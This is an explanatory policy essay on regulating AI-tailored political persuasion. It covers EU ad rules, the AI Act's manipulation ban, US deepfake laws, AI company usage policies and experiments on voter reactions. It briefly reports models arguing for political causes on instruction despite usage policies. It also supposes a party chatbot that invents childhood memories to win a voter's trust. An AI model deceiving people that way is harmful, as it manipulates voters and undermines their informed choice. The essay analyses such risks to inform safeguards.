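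The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians' ads were still running in September despite the withdrawal, and that Meta rejects them when someone points them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures in how platforms handled political ads and coordinated fake accounts during Hungary's April 2026 election.

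Some critics think the law also helped the wrong people. Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent around ten times as much. When the ads disappeared, centrist parties lost a tool that the AfD had hardly used. Who Targets Me thinks this probably helped shape the result of the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt.

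Spending figures can't show that, because they record who bought ads, not how many votes the ads won. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, is less gloomy about the campaigns in eastern Germany, which seem to have become more varied without online ads. But he also thinks that feed algorithms now matter more and that they reward populism. If so, the law reduced a kind of targeting that people could inspect and made one that they can't inspect more important. The European Commission has started to reconsider the details. Its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), a meeting with interested parties on November 4, was meant to clarify the rules and make compliance easier.

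### American rules

US federal agencies have applied older laws to AI. In February 2024, after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI in campaign ads. It said the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used.

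States have done more, and by 2025 more than two dozen had laws on deceptive AI images, audio or video of candidates. Some ban such material close to an election, and others require a label. Courts may overturn some of these laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Another California law, in force since 2019, applies more directly to conversational persuasion. It forbids using a bot online to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. A campaign can comply by disclosing the bot, and the law does not limit how closely the campaign then tailors its arguments.

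None of these American rules limits what a campaign may do with a moral profile. They could apply to a cloned voice telling Ruth to stay home on election day, but not to a truthful text that appeals to purity because a file lists her as a churchgoer.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. The ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Penalties can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

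The threshold is high. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions in the Commission's guidelines, all of which must hold. Someone must sell or use an AI system that employs such a technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional.

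Suppose a party's chatbot invents childhood memories to win Ruth's trust, and she votes for a candidate she would otherwise have rejected. The invented memories probably count as deceptive, and her vote counts as a decision. But the guidelines divide harm into financial, physical and psychological, and a changed vote does not fit easily into any of them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives political targeting as an example of profiling that could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm.

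Ordinary moral tailoring is even less likely to fall under the ban. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which DLA Piper (2025) summarizes as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines also describe personalized ads as "not inherently manipulative", provided that the ads don't use deceptive techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. *Recital 29* of the act makes a similar allowance for common advertising practices that obey the law. A campaign that hides its aims would lose some of this protection, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

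Other parts of the act may matter more for campaigns. It classes AI systems meant to influence elections or voting behavior as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Lawmakers delayed those duties in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new date as December 2, 2027, and adds that the duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. European voters who chat with a party's bot should therefore already be told that it is a bot, but this duty does not require the party to tell them that the bot has a file on their values.

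### Company policies and models that anyone can run

AI companies can refuse uses that the law permits. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic dropped a broad ban on campaign content in September 2025 but still prohibits deception and the targeting of voters. Google's policy mainly covers misleading claims, including claims about democratic processes. A consultant who asked for a different moral argument for each voter would break OpenAI's rules and probably Anthropic's, but not clearly Google's.

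Models don't reliably enforce such rules. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic argued for political causes when Crabtree, Hackenburg and their colleagues told them to. These weren't necessarily violations, because academic research isn't campaigning, but a political party would give a model much the same instructions. Some models are better at refusing to lie, as GPT-5.2 was with conspiracy theories, but that does little to prevent tailored messages that are true.

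Companies can also look for suspicious patterns across an account, such as thousands of political messages to different recipients. This could reveal a campaign whose individual requests all look innocent. But the company has to see the requests, and it often can't with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 forbids users to pass off its output as written by a human, but Meta can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers.

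A propagandist would lose little by switching to an open model, since Hackenburg and colleagues got a small one to persuade as well as an older version of GPT-4o. Company policies therefore work best against persuaders who value convenience or fear embarrassment, such as established political parties.

### What people make of AI outreach

If rules can't stop a message, telling voters about it might help them judge it. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran experiments with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to test how people react to the prospect of AI outreach. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade. The table shows how much each change moved average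 answers on 7-point scales.

| Reaction | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Feeling that it threatens their freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
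| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

People disliked being persuaded and disliked AI outreach, but the use of AI didn't make them less willing to take part. The confidence intervals make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The penalties for AI and persuasive intent added up in the United States and partly overlapped in Britain, whereas the researchers had expected each to make the other worse.

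The paid survey participants were reacting to a description, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the results suggest that a campaign would lose about half a point of goodwill by disclosing that it uses a chatbot, and nothing by keeping quiet unless someone found out. Voluntary labels would therefore put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for making labels compulsory.

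Experiments by Chen, Tormala and their colleagues suggest that labels don't make the arguments themselves less effective. Warning people that a message is meant to persuade them may work better. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite older research in which such warnings reduced persuasion, although a similar warning had no clear effect in *Just the Facts*.

Another possible safeguard is to warn people that an ad has been tailored to them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella and colleagues tested such a warning with ads matched to personality and found that it didn't eliminate the ads' advantage. People's ability to recognize targeted ads is easier to improve. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues ran two experiments with 828 people and found that filling in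 a short questionnaire about their own personality made them up to 26 percentage points better at spotting ads aimed at them. Only describing the personality trait to them didn't help.

A voter could do the same with the MFQ. Someone who knows they score high on purity might notice when a party suddenly starts talking about filth. The course that Selterman and colleagues tested teaches a similar skill. But someone can spot a tailored argument without resisting it, and perhaps people shouldn't always resist. If Ruth notices that a message appeals to her values and still finds it convincing, she may simply agree with it.

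### The volunteer and the foreign account

The table shows how these safeguards would apply to a party's targeted ad and to two harder cases. In one, a volunteer runs an open-weight model on a laptop, pastes in a neighbor's posts and texts the neighbor whatever the model suggests. In the other, a foreign government uses social media accounts to pose as local voters.

| Safeguard | Party's targeted ad | Volunteer's private chatbot | Covert foreign account |
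|---|---|---|---|
| EU limits on profiling | Would catch it | Would usually miss it | Hard to enforce abroad |
| EU ad labels and archive | Would catch it if the party uses an ad service | Would miss private texts | Would miss unpaid posts |
| AI Act's manipulation ban | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Same, and nobody would know | Same, and hard to enforce abroad |
| Duty to disclose AI interactions | Would miss ads, but catch a party's chatbot | Would miss texts the volunteer sends | A covert operator would ignore it |
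| US rules on fake voices and images | Only if it contains one | Would miss text | Would miss text |
| AI company policies | Would catch some uses of hosted models | Would miss an open model | Would catch some uses of hosted models |
| Platforms' checks for fake networks | Not relevant | Would miss it | Best chance of catching it |
| Teaching voters | Might help | Might help | Might help |

Almost none of these rules apply to an individual volunteer. Under European Union law, political opinions that people express in a personal capacity don't count as advertising. This protection is weaker for people who speak for an organization or campaign regularly, so a party that recruited 10,000 volunteers and gave them all the same chatbot could hardly call their messages private opinions. A single volunteer poses less risk because they can text only a limited number of neighbors, who know whom to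 complain to.

The foreign account is more worrying because it can be one of thousands. In the three months before an election, EU rules bar foreign governments from buying political advertising services, and sponsors must declare that they are eligible. But an operator can lie in the declaration, or avoid it by posting for free. Finding such accounts is mostly the platforms' job. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, from November 2026, proposes that large platforms detect coordinated fake behavior early, dismantle the networks behind it and test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election. Because these checks target accounts' behavior rather than their arguments, they could catch a network even if all its posts are true. They might still miss a careful operator who uses a chatbot to run a few accounts.

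### The free-speech objection

Every politician, preacher and union organizer chooses words to suit an audience. Critics of regulation can argue that a government able to punish "manipulative" appeals would use that power mostly against its opponents. Even rules that don't restrict wording can reduce speech, as happened when the platforms left the EU market. A new party with little money may depend on cheap targeted ads to find its first supporters.

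The best reply to the free-speech objection is that a law can restrict the use of personal data without restricting what a political message says. The European Union explicitly chose not to regulate the content of political ads, and the Commission describes its draft election guidelines as content-neutral. A European party may still tell everyone that pollution defiles the land, but it may not secretly build a list of people whose religion makes them likely to agree. Requiring disclosure of who paid for a message also informs voters without stopping anyone from speaking.

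That reply is weaker in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to doctors, treating the limit on data as a limit on speech. An American version of the EU's profiling ban would face a challenge under that precedent, probably a stronger one, because political speech gets more protection than marketing.

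The small measured benefit of tailoring also weakens the arguments both for and against a ban on political profiling. If personal data add as little as they did in the *Levers* experiments, a ban would prevent little persuasion, and campaigns would lose little by obeying it. Privacy is then a better reason for the ban than protecting elections, since people may object to a party keeping a file on their morals whether or not it changes anyone's vote.
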